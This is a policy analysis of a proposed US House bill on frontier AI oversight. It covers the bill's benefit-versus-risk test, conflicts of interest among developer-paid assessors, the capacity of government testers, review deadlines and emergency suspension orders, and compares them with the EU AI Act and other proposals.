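IVOs would measure developers against the House bill's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the Office of Rep. Trahan calls the "benchmark" for their assessments. The simplest way to apply it is to compare expected values:

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the model's expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss if it happens.

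Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule, so the loss would be about $130 billion. The model passes if *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, is below 20/130, or about 15%. Few people would accept a 15% chance of 10,000 deaths in return for a useful product.

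The comparison also leaves out cheap precautions. If the developer's model has a 10% chance of causing this catastrophe, the expected loss is $13 billion, and the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that reduced the chance to 1% would cut the expected loss by $11.7 billion. Any sensible rule would require the safeguard, but this test doesn't, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. British workplace-safety law avoids the problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes.

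The definition also doesn't specify which benefits count. If two companies offer nearly identical models, the second gives customers little they couldn't already get, but it adds another set of weights that someone could steal. Counting all of its sales as benefits would greatly overstate its value. The test also allows more risk from the most capable models, because their benefits are larger.

The bill could be read more strictly. It requires "consideration" of probability and magnitude but specifies no formula, so the Under Secretary could give extra weight to very large losses, or approve only IVO plans that include a search for cheap safeguards. Congress could more simply add a duty to take reasonable precautions. The EU's Code of Practice instead calls for each signatory to define beforehand what risk it will accept and to go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. This is easier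 to apply than a comparison with speculative benefits, but each provider chooses its own limit.

### When the assessed company pays

Developers would hire their own auditors and IVOs, much as companies that issue bonds have hired credit-rating agencies since the 1970s. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever agency gave the best ratings. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. US rules had long given special weight to ratings from officially recognised agencies, so recognition alone didn't prevent this.

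Changing who chooses and pays auditors can help considerably. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their inspections repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Testers chosen and paid by an AI developer have the same incentive to report good results, though AI systems are harder to measure than smoke.

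The House bill would address part of the problem by barring compliance auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring fees that depend on the result. The Under Secretary would also write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, including rules on their funding. But a developer could still replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one. If three IVOs shared seven clients equally, each client would supply over 40% of its IVO's income from this work, so losing one would be a serious risk even if no client ever threatened to leave. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a common fund, though Congress would probably have to authorise this.

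The industry objects less to private assessment than to most kinds of regulation. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the House bill's audit requirement, though it hasn't endorsed the whole bill. This was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work. OpenAI's support is some evidence that the requirement is workable, and a reason to look closely at who would choose the assessors.

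Companies have also voluntarily promised outside checks. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP, but nobody can fine a signatory that appoints a weak auditor. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the developer. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

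An embedded evaluator could see an early version of a model and watch the company decide how to respond to a bad result, which a yearly auditor cannot do. But evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. American bank regulators also station examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate them partly for this reason. The company can also withdraw its pledge, so an embedded evaluator is least protected when the findings are inconvenient for the company.

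### Public testing bodies

Government testers don't need developers' fees, and they can use classified information about real attackers. But CAISI and the UK's AISI get access to models through voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse access or grant it too late for testers to do much. AISI's 32-step simulated attack shows that a public body can build tests as demanding as a company's. Neither body can stop a release, and both can come under political pressure even though they are independent of the industry. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

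The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these aren't enough to establish whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly. It can require access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access faces the same fines as one that breaks its other duties.

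In the first known use of these powers, the AI Office sent requests for information on 29 August 2026, four weeks after the powers took effect. Requests are the normal first step, so they aren't evidence that the Commission suspects a breach. The Office has not yet tried to carry out a full evaluation against a provider's wishes, so it is unclear whether it can.

Its evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each model that Epoch AI had listed at or above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and the number of models has grown since. A single serious evaluation might take weeks of work from a biologist, several security specialists and engineers to build the testing software. The unit could probably examine only a few models closely each year and would have to rely on providers' reports for the rest. Outside experts can help, though many of the best work for developers or for the private evaluators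 that developers hire.

Some members of Congress want the US government to do more testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient on their own, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring.

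### Deadlines for a government test

A plan from Senator Maria Cantwell would also have the federal government test advanced models by a deadline. Her wider framework requires developers to report incidents promptly, including loss of control over autonomous agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Critics object to the deadline because a developer could release its model if an understaffed agency didn't finish testing in time.

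The objection is strongest when several models arrive together. Suppose an agency has a 60-day deadline and three teams that each need 30 days to test a model. It can test six models in that time. If eight companies each submit a model in the same week, as might happen when rivals race to match each other, two models reach the market untested, though their developers have done nothing wrong. Those two could be the most dangerous of the eight. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also choose to submit at a busy time.

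American drug law once had such a default. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected, though the agency could extend the period. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and manufacturers have since needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

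Requiring approval moves the burden of delay to the developer. If the agency is short of staff, safe models wait too, and small companies may run out of money first. The amuse on X newsletter argues that a shortage of private assessors can similarly have the effect of a ban. Since 1992, the FDA has dealt with delays by charging manufacturers fees to hire reviewers and by setting target dates for reviews. A drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses its date.

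The same approach would work for AI testing. Legislators unwilling to require approval could still let the agency extend its deadline once for a model with worrying early results, so that the model wouldn't reach the market merely because testers were busy.

### After a bad finding

Most findings would not stop a model. If an IVO reports that a very large developer's safeguards are inadequate, the House bill gives the developer 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

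The IVO may conclude that the planned changes are still inadequate. The bill's section on verification sets fines for developers that refuse access or fail to report, but not for those that ignore a correction. The Under Secretary's regulations could close this gap because they must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill gives no details and specifies no fine for failing to take that action. The developer would at least have to publish a redacted version of the report, which might embarrass it into acting.

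Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Two obvious additions would be a daily fine for leaving a serious deficiency uncorrected and a power to limit new features or customers until the developer had fixed the problem. Officials might be more willing to use that power than to order a suspension, because it is less drastic.

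If the IVO decides the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to allow it.

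A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Here is how the dates would work for a developer that used all the time available to it:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
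| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and each 90-day renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and only after deciding on any requested hearing. In the example, that leaves five days. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the model can be used again, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The limit on second orders protects developers from a series of temporary orders that amount to a permanent ban. But a dangerous model could return to use because the final order was a day late, so it would be useful to let a judge grant a short extension.

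Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

How often the Secretary could use this power depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present for years before any harm happens. A literal reading would let the Secretary act against almost any serious danger, which would answer much of Fathom's criticism. The developer would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means the harm itself is close, and that the emergency procedure makes little sense otherwise. Congress could avoid this dispute by specifying how close the harm must be.

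### Powers under other laws and proposals

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The House bill lacks these intermediate steps. The EU's procedure has no emergency time limit and doesn't require the risk to be imminent. The Commission hasn't yet used any of its corrective powers.

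Anthropic's draft bill would involve a judge earlier, because the government would need a court order to stop a release. The developer would get an independent hearing before it loses money. But the judge would have to assess evidence about the model's capabilities, possibly within days, and the model might already be available during the case.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

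The power applies only if an incident happened outside structured testing and involved a system that the company offers to others. The July breach at Hugging Face, which happened shortly before Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, might not have qualified because it began inside an internal evaluation with an unreleased model. The emergency orders in the U.S. House bill on frontier models could apply to internal use, and they don't require that any harm has occurred.

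Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to block a model. If the government's testers found that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, they could warn the developer and the trusted partners, but the developer could release the model anyway. Officials have instead used export controls and informal requests. Representative Trahan called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

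Her bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order with that purpose. Officials couldn't use export controls instead, but only if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reason. An administration that cited foreign access to sensitive technology, as it could have done with Anthropic's models in June, might still be able to restrict a model without a technical assessment or a hearing.
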